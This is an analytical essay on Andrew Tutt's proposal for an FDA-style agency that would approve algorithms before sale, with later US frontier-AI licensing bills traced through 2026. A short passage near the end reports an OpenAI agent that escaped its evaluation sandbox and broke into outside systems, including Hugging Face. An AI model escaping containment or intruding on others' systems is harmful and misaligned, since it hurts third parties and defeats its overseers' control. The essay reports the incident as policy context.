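# Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms": the proposal to approve algorithms before they reach the market

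## Why did Tutt want a federal agency to approve algorithms?

*An FDA for Algorithms* is an article by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. Tutt was then an attorney-adviser in the Office of Legal Counsel at the US Department of Justice, and wrote in a personal capacity. He had posted a draft on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository for working papers, in March 2016. Tutt argues that the United States should create a federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. Developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms could not sell or distribute them until the agency agreed that they were safe and effective for their intended use and had satisfactory safeguards against harmful misuse. The great majority of algorithms would not need approval.

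Tutt's proposal is a form of pre-market approval, which keeps a product off the market until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. This is a strong form of ex ante regulation, meaning control before harm can occur. Most American products are subject to looser, ex post regulation, under which companies can sell a product without approval but face lawsuits and penalties if it hurts people. Even Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who wanted approval for new financial products, conceded in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012) that it was uncommon outside medicine. Anyone who wants it for software therefore has to explain why software is different, and Tutt starts with how people now make it.

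### Programs that learn

At its simplest, an algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. Traditionally, a programmer wrote the instructions and, if something went wrong, could find the mistake by rereading them. Tutt's example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched through possible moves and replies, usually six to eight moves ahead, and picked the move that led to the best position. It judged positions using more than eight thousand features of the board, most of which its engineers had chosen and weighted by hand. Tutt compares it to a Swiss watch because people had designed every component.

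Giraffe, a chess program that Matthew Lai described in 2015, learned what to look for on the board by playing against itself. After 72 hours of training on a single machine, it played, by Tutt's account, at least comparably to the best expert-designed programs, some of which had been tuned for decades. Because no engineer had chosen the features Giraffe used, there was no way to look them up.

Algorithms vary in how much people specify in advance. In a simple spam filter, people may decide that an email's words and attachments matter, and the program calculates how much weight to give each. A more ambitious filter is given millions of labeled emails and determines which features are relevant. Tutt expected the most important future programs to be of this second kind, with vast data and only vague goals to work from.

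Tutt thinks algorithms will be low in predictability, meaning how easily people can foresee their outputs, and in explainability, meaning how easily people can account for those outputs afterwards. A program that is hard to predict may be more dangerous than anyone knows, and one that is hard to explain is hard to repair. People are often unpredictable too, but Tutt says humans evolved to read one another and have no similar advantage with machines.

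Tutt's evidence is two incidents. One took place in 2011, when IBM's question-answering program Watson beat two of the greatest players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but made an error that no human contestant would have made. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both humans wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. IBM's engineers suggested that the program gave little weight to category titles, that there are American towns called Toronto, that the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League, and that the program might have failed to connect Chicago's airports with the war. They could not say which explanation was right, and they had no ready way to train the program to avoid the mistake. Tutt notes in a footnote that Watson had very low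 confidence in the answer, which pleased the engineers. This slightly weakens his argument, since a program that reports low confidence in an answer gives its operators some warning.

The other incident is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla running on its Autopilot driving system did not brake for a tractor-trailer turning left in front of it. The radar and camera may have missed the trailer, or the software may have failed to tell its white side from a bright sky or mistaken it for an overhead sign. The system may also have detected the trailer but been unable to stop in time. Tutt admits that the algorithms may not have failed at all, so the crash is poor evidence that learned programs fail in strange ways. It supports the next step of his argument much better, because months later nobody could say whether the software was to blame for the man's death.

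### Harm without a culprit

Injured people who sue for compensation under tort law must show that they were wronged and by whom. Tutt thinks both will be hard to show when a program produced by machine learning causes the injury.

One reason was that an algorithm's responsibility for harm is hard to measure. Courts have a workable idea of what makes a person negligent, but no similar idea for a program. A self-driving car might cause one collision on purpose to prevent a worse one, and it could be very hard afterwards to tell that choice from a malfunction.

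Harm can also be hard to trace to its source, even where the legal standard is clear. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a machine-learning program, and the program rejects too many members of one group. The cause could be a programmer's typo, a design flaw, bad training data, or prejudice in society at large that the data reflected. It could also be chance, with no discrimination anywhere. Tutt thinks that finding the cause would be close to impossible in some cases.

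Finally, when an algorithm causes harm, somebody has to decide who is to blame. One firm may give away code that others copy, alter and use in ways its author never imagined. Another may sell only training data. A third may sell a trading service in which a human must confirm every trade the program suggests. It is unclear how much each firm should pay.

Tutt concludes that the courts will act too late. For most products, lawsuits and damaged reputations correct dangerous designs quickly enough. He argues that they don't when a product does severe harm slowly, when it fails rarely but disastrously, or when nobody can trace the harm to a maker. One way around this would be a rule that makes the seller pay for the harm regardless of what went wrong inside the program. Tutt leaves his proposed agency to decide how to divide liability, and in a footnote he sets aside a federal system of tort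 law because Congress has not usually created such systems. His argument is therefore weaker against a reformed liability system than against the existing one.

Tutt mentions criminal law alongside tort law but says little about it. The law professor Ryan Calo explains the difficulty with criminal law in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a Brookings Institution white paper to which Tutt acknowledges a debt. Calo notes that criminal statutes commonly require intent, which a program lacks. He cites an artist's program that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where the artist lived, many statutes would not apply to the artist. Calo feared a growing number of "victims without perpetrators". He also saw the opposite danger, that people would shelve useful machines for fear of uncertain and boundless liability.

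### Why not the states, or the agencies that already exist?

Even if courts are too slow to regulate algorithms, Tutt rejects leaving the job to state regulators or to the federal agencies that already supervise cars, aircraft and medicines.

Tutt prefers a federal agency to state regulation mainly because a program sold over the internet or built into a car crosses state lines at once, and its maker would face up to fifty different standards. He also expects generalist state judges to adapt slowly and fitfully to the technology, and he considers state legislatures as open as any federal agency to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. State regulation does have advantages. State courts adapted tort law to the automobile, and competition among states sometimes produces better rules. Federal agencies also have known faults, which Tutt takes from the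 judge Stephen Breyer: tunnel vision about their own mission, a habit of focusing on whatever risk is in the news, and inconsistent treatment of similar risks. Breyer's remedy was more expertise and more insulation from politics, and Tutt thinks a well-designed federal agency can supply both at least as well as a state can.

Tutt expects developers to welcome preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because it could shield them from local rules and some lawsuits. Consumers would lose some of their ability to sue, a remedy he thinks will work badly for them anyway. Whether that is a good trade depends on how badly the remedy would work, and Tutt supports his view with reasons but no data.

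Tutt's main argument against relying on the existing federal agencies is that the same learning program might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration would judge it by different standards, and what one agency learned would not reach the other. Calo gave an example of the shortage of expertise. When Toyota drivers complained of sudden acceleration, Congress wanted to know whether software was the cause. NHTSA could not answer the question and had to ask NASA, which cleared the software in 2011.

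Tutt also draws on Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's *Making Credit Safer* (2008), which called for a single federal regulator of consumer credit and which Tutt treats as the founding argument for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bar-Gill and Warren found that the banking agencies had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, since their main business was keeping banks sound. The Federal Trade Commission was motivated to protect borrowers but couldn't regulate banks. As an example of the result, they noted that the banking agencies knew of questionable subprime lending in 2004 but issued their first guidance in September 2006 and proposed binding rules only in January 2008.

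Tutt says that these arguments apply with similar force to algorithms, but he seems to me to lack the evidence for that. NHTSA and the aviation regulator exist to keep people safe, so it is not obvious that they lack motivation, and Tutt offers no record of inaction comparable to the one on subprime loans. He even reports in a footnote that NHTSA had just issued guidance on self-driving cars close to what his own agency would produce, and might ask Congress for the power to approve the technology before it reached the road. He replies that the guidance covers only cars and that NHTSA's expertise is doubtful. This supports creating a shared pool of experts, but does not yet justify taking the decision away from NHTSA. Tutt wavers on this point. He first says that the new agency would be worth having even if others kept primary jurisdiction, then a few pages later that it must have "ultimate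 authority" over algorithmic safety in every kind of product.

### Three qualities, and where they came from

Tutt's positive case for one central agency rests on three qualities of the algorithms that worry him. They are complex, so buyers need an expert to judge the benefits and risks, which they could judge for themselves with ordinary goods. They are opaque, by which he mostly means that it is hard to trace who is responsible for a harm, so markets and courts correct harms too slowly. And some are unusually dangerous, because they may run a power grid, assist in surgery or drive a car.

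The list follows Posner and Weyl closely, as Tutt acknowledges in his footnotes. They had asked why financial products should go through an approval process like the one for drugs when televisions do not, and gave three answers. First, shoppers know their own taste in televisions better than any expert could, but in medicine and finance the expert usually knows better. Second, feedback is late and muddled, since a drug may take years to show its side effects and a bad investment may do well until the next crisis. Third, the worst outcomes are rare but can be devastating. Unlike Tutt, Posner and Weyl had a fairly definite test. Their agency would ask whether people were likely to use a product more for insuring against risk than for gambling, and they expected most of the work to be calculation with public data. They still thought that defining a "financial product" was possibly their hardest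 problem. "Algorithm" is no easier to define, which is one reason so much of Tutt's scheme depends on sorting algorithms into classes.

Tutt borrowed from each of these predecessors, but not all of them wanted approval before sale. He took three features of his agency from Bar-Gill and Warren: regulation ex ante, a broad mandate in place of piecemeal statutes, and one regulator that follows the product whoever makes it. But they used "ex ante" to mean rules written in advance, which an agency could enforce by inspection or through later lawsuits, and they did not propose that every new credit card should wait for a licence. Tutt took his diagnosis of the problem from Calo, who wanted a small body of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, courts and legislatures. Calo called a full enforcement body for robotics, at that stage, "deeply inadvisable". Only Posner and Weyl had proposed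 requiring permission before sale. Tutt took that requirement from them, and it had the least support of the three ideas he borrowed.

### Drugs, disasters and the argument from history

Tutt anticipates three objections. The first is that it is too soon to regulate such a young technology. He answers that algorithms develop exponentially, so the country may go from "too soon" to "too late" with almost no time in between. The second is that algorithms don't need heavy oversight. He replies that they do, because they are opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous. The third is that regulation is harmful in principle. He responds that some regulation is inevitable, so the choice is between slow, piecemeal regulation and a comprehensive, forward-looking approach.

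These replies are brief. A believer in courts would say that working slowly, case by case, is how we learn what the rules should be, and Tutt's only answer is his prediction that change will be fast. But he doesn't put much weight on these replies. He relies more on the history of the FDA, which survived the same objections.

Tutt compares algorithms to drugs. Chemists often do not know why a drug works, and the body is too complicated for them to foresee its side effects. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it found that the drug treated erectile dysfunction, and the hair-loss treatment Rogaine began as a medicine for high blood pressure. Regulators therefore rely on trials, which show what a drug does to patients whether or not anyone knows how. If nobody can predict what a learned program will do from its code, the results of a controlled trial might let an agency reviewer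 evaluate it better than a judge could, while reading the code alone would not.

The FDA's history begins with the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which Congress passed after a public outcry over adulterated and mislabelled goods. According to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, the Act set rules on purity and labelling, and the Department of Agriculture bureau that enforced it became the FDA in 1930. The Act did not require anyone to test medicines for safety.

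In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting, poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to Carol Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), written for the FDA's own magazine, the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died in 15 states. Selling an untested poison was legal, and the FDA could seize the stock only because the product was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Tutt writes that most of the dead were children, but Jef Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (2013) gives 71 adults and 34 children. The following year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which introduced review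 of new drugs before sale.

This power was weaker than Tutt's account suggests. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to a later FDA history of drug regulation.

That arrangement faced a test in the autumn of 1960, when an American manufacturer applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used abroad. The application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, the agency's newest reviewer. Her supervisors thought it an easy one, and it was only her second, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The animal results did not support the maker's claims, and the FDA held the drug back for about a year, during which doctors abroad discovered that it caused terrible birth defects. Thousands of children suffered them worldwide, but only a handful in the United States, where the company had been giving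 the drug to doctors as an "experiment" that the law left almost unsupervised. Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that tightened the rules for trials, required proof that a drug worked as well as proof that it was safe, and made the agency's explicit approval a condition of sale. Full pre-market approval, which Tutt wants for algorithms, dates from those amendments.

Tutt sees a stable pattern in which a crisis leads to public demand and then to new powers, and he concludes that the country should create an agency for algorithms before the crisis arrives. But if Congress gives the FDA power only after people have died or nearly died, then, going by that history, Congress will ignore Tutt until an algorithm kills enough people. He can fairly say that the pattern is bad and worth breaking, but he then needs other grounds for thinking that it can be broken and that breaking it would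 be wise.

The historical record gives slightly more reason than Tutt's own account to think that the pattern of regulating only after a disaster can be broken. Ballentine writes that by 1937 people had known for years that the 1906 Act was obsolete and had settled most of their arguments over its replacement, but the effort had stalled in Congress. The 1962 amendments were also a pending bill before disaster struck, and the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* traces them largely to hearings held by Senator Estes Kefauver. Much of the thinking behind both laws therefore came before the disasters, which then produced the votes to pass them. That supports drafting a law early, a more modest goal than passing one early. Even that support is limited, because Ballentine says that the section on new drugs, which Tutt wants to copy, went into the 1938 Act to prevent another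 such tragedy.

Thalidomide is Tutt's best evidence that early action is wise. Congress created the power to review drugs because of a poisonous solvent in an elixir, and a generation later a reviewer used that power to keep out thalidomide, a sedative whose danger nobody had suspected when the law passed. Germany and Britain did not keep it out. The elixir is weaker evidence for Tutt. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the poison, so the problem in 1937 was that nobody had to run a test that everybody knew how to run. With algorithms, Tutt worries that people may not know which test to run, and his agency would need such a test to do better than the courts.

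## How would classification and approval have worked?

Tutt orders his proposed agency's powers from lightest to heaviest. The agency would start by classifying algorithms and publishing standards for them. It could also make companies disclose how their algorithms work. Its strongest power would be to require companies to get its approval before selling an algorithm. Tutt's sample standards include numbers, so anyone can check what a company would have to prove.

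### Sorting algorithms into types

The agency would first have to decide which algorithms to scrutinize. Tutt suggests sorting algorithms by how predictable, explainable and generally intelligent they are, and offers a possible scale.

| Type | Nickname | What puts a program in this type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "White Box" | It is fully deterministic and only follows instructions fixed in advance |
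| 1 | "Grey Box" | It is not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain how it varies |
| 2 | "Black Box" | It has emergent properties that people find hard or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | "Sentient" | It can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | "Singularity" | It is capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it can produce learning programs better than itself |

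Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types would face scrutiny, though Tutt does not say at which type it would begin.

Types 0 to 2 of the scale rank programs by how well people understand them, while Types 3 and 4 rank them by what they can do. A program can be both capable and hard to understand, so it may fit two types.

None of the scale's five descriptions mentions harm either, although Tutt writes elsewhere in the article that the agency should classify algorithms by their potential for harm, in ordinary use and through misuse. Going by the table alone, the agency would examine a black-box program that learns which films people like before a white-box program that opens a valve in a chemical plant. Yet a mistake in the valve program could kill people, while Tutt says that programs like the film one are not necessarily dangerous if they fail. The agency could rate harm separately,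 but it would need a scale of harm, which Tutt does not supply.

### Where a present-day model would fall

The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots are black boxes by Tutt's definition. Whether they are also Type 3 depends on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 such tests, each lasting up to five minutes, with university students and paid online participants. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when it was given only a minimal instruction to convince the judge that it was human.

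The same model could therefore move between Type 2 and Type 3 when somebody rewrote its instructions. A company that wanted to stay out of Type 3 could train its model to admit to being a machine. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules and so would count as a white box. Judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a much newer language model, 21% of the time. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of their games, and ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly measure intelligence. It doesn't measure sentience either, although Tutt nicknamed Type 3 "Sentient".

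Type 4 is harder to apply because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how much the company's coding agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, speed up its research. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Performance was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

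Outside evidence comes from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

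Today's most capable models help to build their successors, but people still direct much of the work. Tutt's scale has no category for a program that does only part of this work. In 2017 he thought recursive self-improvement was probably a long way off, so he had little reason to divide Type 4 into stages. An agency using his scale today would need to divide it, because the most capable models all fall between the last two categories.

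### Standards and disclosure

After classifying an algorithm, the agency could publish guidance on how well the algorithm should perform. The guidance would depend on the algorithm's expected use, which errors were critical and which acceptable, and the legal rule likely to apply to accidents. Tutt gives three samples of such guidance.

| Program | Sample standard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles; also fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance | Risk of death and injury per mile in 2012 |
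| Stock-trading program | The company predicts from past data, with 95% confidence, how much returns will vary, and tells investors | Price volatility, a common measure of a security's risk |
| Program that screens job applicants | With 95% confidence, the favored applicants do not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20% | The "80% rule" in federal guidelines on hiring |

Design standards would cover a program's internal workings. The agency would develop satisfactory measures of predictability and explainability, and advise developers on how to meet them. Tutt suggests that developers could test a black box until they found the hidden features that made it work, then build a more transparent program that performed as well. He offers no measure of explainability, so these standards are much less developed than the ones for performance. Liability standards would divide the cost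 of harm among the people who write, adapt, distribute and use a program. For these too, he describes only a process for setting the standards, in which the agency would bring together companies, open-source developers, customers and potential victims.

Disclosure rules would go further by making companies reveal information about their algorithms. Tutt takes a spectrum from Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), in which disclosure varies by depth, audience and timing. It runs from a cursory account given to a few outside experts, perhaps after years of delay, to a thorough account given to the public at once. The agency could ask only for an outside body's certification of the code or training data. It could ask for a plain description of how the program works, how effective it is and which errors are most likely, much as companies describe their risks to investors. Or it could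 demand technical details, overriding state protection for trade secrets if necessary.

Tutt calls these measures "soft-touch" regulation because they do not limit what companies may build or release. The label fits the certificate better than the forced publication of trade secrets. The middle option is weak because a company can only warn people about errors it knows of, and Tutt worries most about errors that nobody has foreseen. He also cites Posner and Weyl's view that disclosure is a "notoriously weak" form of regulation.

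### Approval before deployment

Tutt spends less than a page on how approval would work. The agency and the applicant would design studies to test whether the program met the relevant performance standard. The agency could also approve a program with conditions. In Tutt's example, a company could sell driving software as cruise control for use on highways only. Anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm, or used an approved one for an unapproved purpose ("off-label"), could face legal penalties. This restriction on off-label use would be stricter than American drug law, under which doctors may prescribe an approved medicine for other purposes.

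Tutt does not say how long a review would take, who would run the trials, or whether a company would need fresh approval after updating its program. The last omission matters because companies revise software far more often than drugs. He is more specific about the agency's structure. He admires the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director and could write rules, bring cases and decide them. A federal appeals court had just held that a single director with protected tenure was unconstitutional, and Tutt acknowledges that his agency might need a commission instead.

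### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The standard for self-driving cars is the easiest to test. If fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). To rule out a rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, the company must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of having no fatal accidents. That requires an *rm* of about 3.0, or about 265 million miles. If there is one fatal accident, *rm* must be 4.74, and the company needs about 420 million miles in total. With two it needs about 557 million, and with three about 686 million.

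This test is harder than Tutt implies. He writes that a car might have to "replicate" the safety of a typical vehicle in 2012, but a car exactly that safe would fail about 95% of the time. A car with half as many fatal accidents per mile would still have only a 22% chance of covering 265 million miles without one. To give that safer car an 80% chance of passing, the agency would have to extend the trial to about 1.7 billion miles and allow up to twelve fatal accidents.

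Tutt applies the figure of 1.13 to fatal accidents, but it should be a count of people killed, since he takes it from federal road statistics and labels its basis "risk of death". One accident can kill several people, so this slip makes the test a little easier. If ten fatal accidents killed eleven people, for example, the matching limit would be about 1.03, and a company with a clean record would need about 290 million miles to pass.

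When the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined how many miles such a proof would need in *Driving to Safety* (2016), no company had come close to driving that far without a human at the wheel. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven that far. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer causing any injury. If none of those miles included a fatal accident, Waymo would have narrowly met the standard as Tutt wrote it, but not the version that uses 1.03.

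Those headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries, so they don't show whether there were any fatal accidents. In a table for the period to March 2026, when the total was about 220 million miles, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a reduction of 94%. That implies human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo had about three. If even one of the three was fatal, Waymo is still well short of the 420 million miles it would need.

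Tutt's standard covers accidents that the algorithm is "involved in", which would presumably include those it didn't cause. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace it would reach 420 million around the end of March 2027, provided that this was its only fatal accident.

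Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the agency could check Tutt's other limit, 80 injuries per 100 million miles, much sooner. But Waymo's cars might fail it. Waymo says they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. This implies about 185 such crashes, or 68 per 100 million miles. If each hurt 1.2 people on average, the rate would be 82 injuries per 100 million miles, just over the limit. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison would be far over it, with about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles by the same arithmetic.

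The most likely explanation is that Tutt used a national average, which includes long stretches of open highway, whereas Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets. The two sources may also define an injury differently. In either case, the agency would need a separate limit for each kind of road and would have to restrict its approvals accordingly. Waymo's cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so their record is poor evidence of how safe they would be on a rural highway. But narrower approvals need more data. Waymo has driven furthest in Phoenix, where it had covered about 81 million miles by March, less than a third of the distance the fatality standard requires even if no one is killed.

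Waymo also gathered this evidence by running a taxi service, which it could not have done if the law had required it to prove its fatality rate before deployment. Tutt's conditional approval could solve this problem, although he doesn't use it for this purpose. The agency could allow a small fleet on a few streets, monitor the injury rate, and allow more cars as the evidence improved. The public would then be part of the trial, like patients in a drug trial, but pedestrians would not have agreed to it.

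### Hiring, trading and everything else

The hiring standard requires far less data. Suppose a program considers 500 applicants from each of two groups and selects 250 from one and 220 from the other. The selection rates are 50% and 44%, a ratio of 0.88, which is above the 0.80 in the federal guidelines. But Tutt asks for 95% confidence. With samples of this size, the one-sided lower bound on the ratio is about 0.79, so the program fails. With the same selection rates and about 680 applicants in each group, it would pass.

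The result also depends on how one reads the standard. The federal rule compares selection rates, but Tutt writes that the favored pool must not "underrepresent" a group by more than 20%. In the example, the second group makes up half of the applicants and 47% of those selected, so it is underrepresented by only about 6%, and the program passes easily even after allowing for chance. The agency would have to say which comparison it meant before any company could comply. It would also need a separate test of whether the program picked good workers, since a program that chose people at random would do well on this standard.

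The trading standard amounts to a disclosure rule. A reckless program would satisfy it as long as the company predicted the recklessness accurately and told investors. The standard also relies on past data, which may contain nothing like the next financial crisis.

A numerical standard works best when people agree on what counts as a failure, can count how often the program had the chance to fail, and know how well humans do at the same task. Programs for hiring and for diagnosing disease come close to meeting these conditions. A company can test either kind on old records before anyone's job or health depends on it, although those records may not show how a rejected applicant would have performed. Cars meet the conditions too, but their rarest and worst failures only show up after hundreds of millions of miles on real roads. Software that runs a power grid is harder to assess, because there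 are few grids and a serious failure might happen once in decades. The agency would have to rely on simulations and tests of smaller faults, then judge how well those predicted a blackout. A general-purpose model has no obvious unit for counting chances to fail, such as the mile or the job applicant. The agency could measure how often the model gave dangerous help in a set of test conversations, but the harm would also depend on who was using it and what they were trying to do.

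## Which later plans resemble Tutt's, and how close has the United States come to adopting one?

Several later plans resemble Tutt's, but there is little sign that his article inspired them. Legal scholars cite it widely, while the politicians behind the bills of 2026 give other reasons for acting. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that she was moved to act by the announcement of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with groundbreaking cyber abilities, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Schiff (2026) says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline, would sort AI into graded levels, as Tutt wanted to, but takes the idea from the Department of Energy's hazard categories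 for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

A later plan's comparison with the FDA doesn't show that Tutt influenced it either, because Posner and Weyl had made the same comparison for finance five years before his article came out. Any comments Tutt may have made on the later plans have played no visible part in the debate.

### From particular uses to frontier models

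Tutt wanted an agency to judge a program for an intended use, such as driving on highways. Most later plans cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Because people use these models for almost anything, a regulator cannot easily judge whether one is safe and effective for its purpose. These plans therefore drop effectiveness and focus on whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, for example, would form a scale of harm covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which Tutt's five types did not provide.

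In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could take the license away from a company that broke its safety rules.

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why frontier AI models are hard to control. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model they have released, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. The first reason is close to Tutt's worry about predictability. The third makes the case for early review stronger than it is for drugs, because a company can recall a bad batch of pills but not a file that thousands of people have copied. Anderljung and colleagues suggested safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means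 of enforcement, which might include a license to deploy a frontier model and possibly another to develop one. A development license goes further than Tutt, who wanted approval before sale or distribution, but it makes sense if a model can do harm before it leaves the company.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law covering sophisticated general-purpose models. It also covered models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition, which kept some of Tutt's concern with particular uses. Companies would register with an independent oversight body and need a license, which would require them to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. This is more like licensing a drug factory than approving a drug, because a company with good procedures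 could keep its license and still release a dangerous model.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is much closer to Tutt's proposal in form. Salvador proposed that the largest AI projects should need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, based on experiments showing that the model was safe. He cited the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as precedents. He also admitted that specifying what a model must show before deployment and designing reliable experiments would be hard, problems that Tutt had largely left to his proposed agency. In the same period, a U.S. Senate bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and companies that rent out computing power.

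None of this became law, and political support for licensing faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS saw a consensus forming around the milder idea that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill took a different approach. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it would have given the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program offering standardized and classified tests of advanced AI. Developers would have had to take part in order to deploy their systems, but the systems would not have had to pass. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, also required the Secretary to use the results to recommend a permanent form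 of federal oversight within 360 days, and to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization. Tutt wanted an agency that would develop its tests as it went along, whereas this bill would have collected a year of test results before Congress decided what kind of regulator it wanted. That order seems sensible if nobody yet knows which tests predict harm.

### The White House denies licensing, then stops a model

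Interest in approval revived after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On May 6, 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett came closer to Tutt's title than anyone else in this history when he compared the review of new AI models to drug approval, "just like an FDA drug".

The executive order of June 2 did much less than that remark suggested. It provided for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The threshold for which models it covered was classified, so the public could not check it. The order also stated expressly that it created no licensing requirement. Even the weak drug law of 1938 went further, because it let the FDA block a product.

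The government nevertheless kept a model from its users over the summer, when it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, another of its models, for some weeks. Export controls can require a company to get a license before it gives foreigners access to certain technology. A model sold over the internet may have foreign users from its first day, so these controls can disrupt the whole product.

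LawAI, apparently with this episode in mind, objects that the government used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to pass a law to fix this. This is a better argument for a statute than most of Tutt's, because it doesn't depend on predicting how dangerous algorithms will become. If officials are going to stop models anyway, a law could at least specify what companies must prove, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal.

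### The July bills

An incident in July somewhat resembled the crises in Tutt's history of the FDA, though it was much less harmful. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was evaluating it. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI took responsibility and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation.

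Approval before release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing and at least one of the models was still internal. Unlike a drug, an AI agent with an internet connection can harm the public without anyone taking it out of the laboratory. Applying Tutt's plan to frontier models would therefore require reviewing them earlier than he proposed, or adding rules about how companies test and use them internally.

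On the day OpenAI took responsibility, Sen. Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Two days later, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was already in preparation. In June, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had published a draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the two versions, notes that the core of the 269-page draft was introduced as a bill only seven weeks later.

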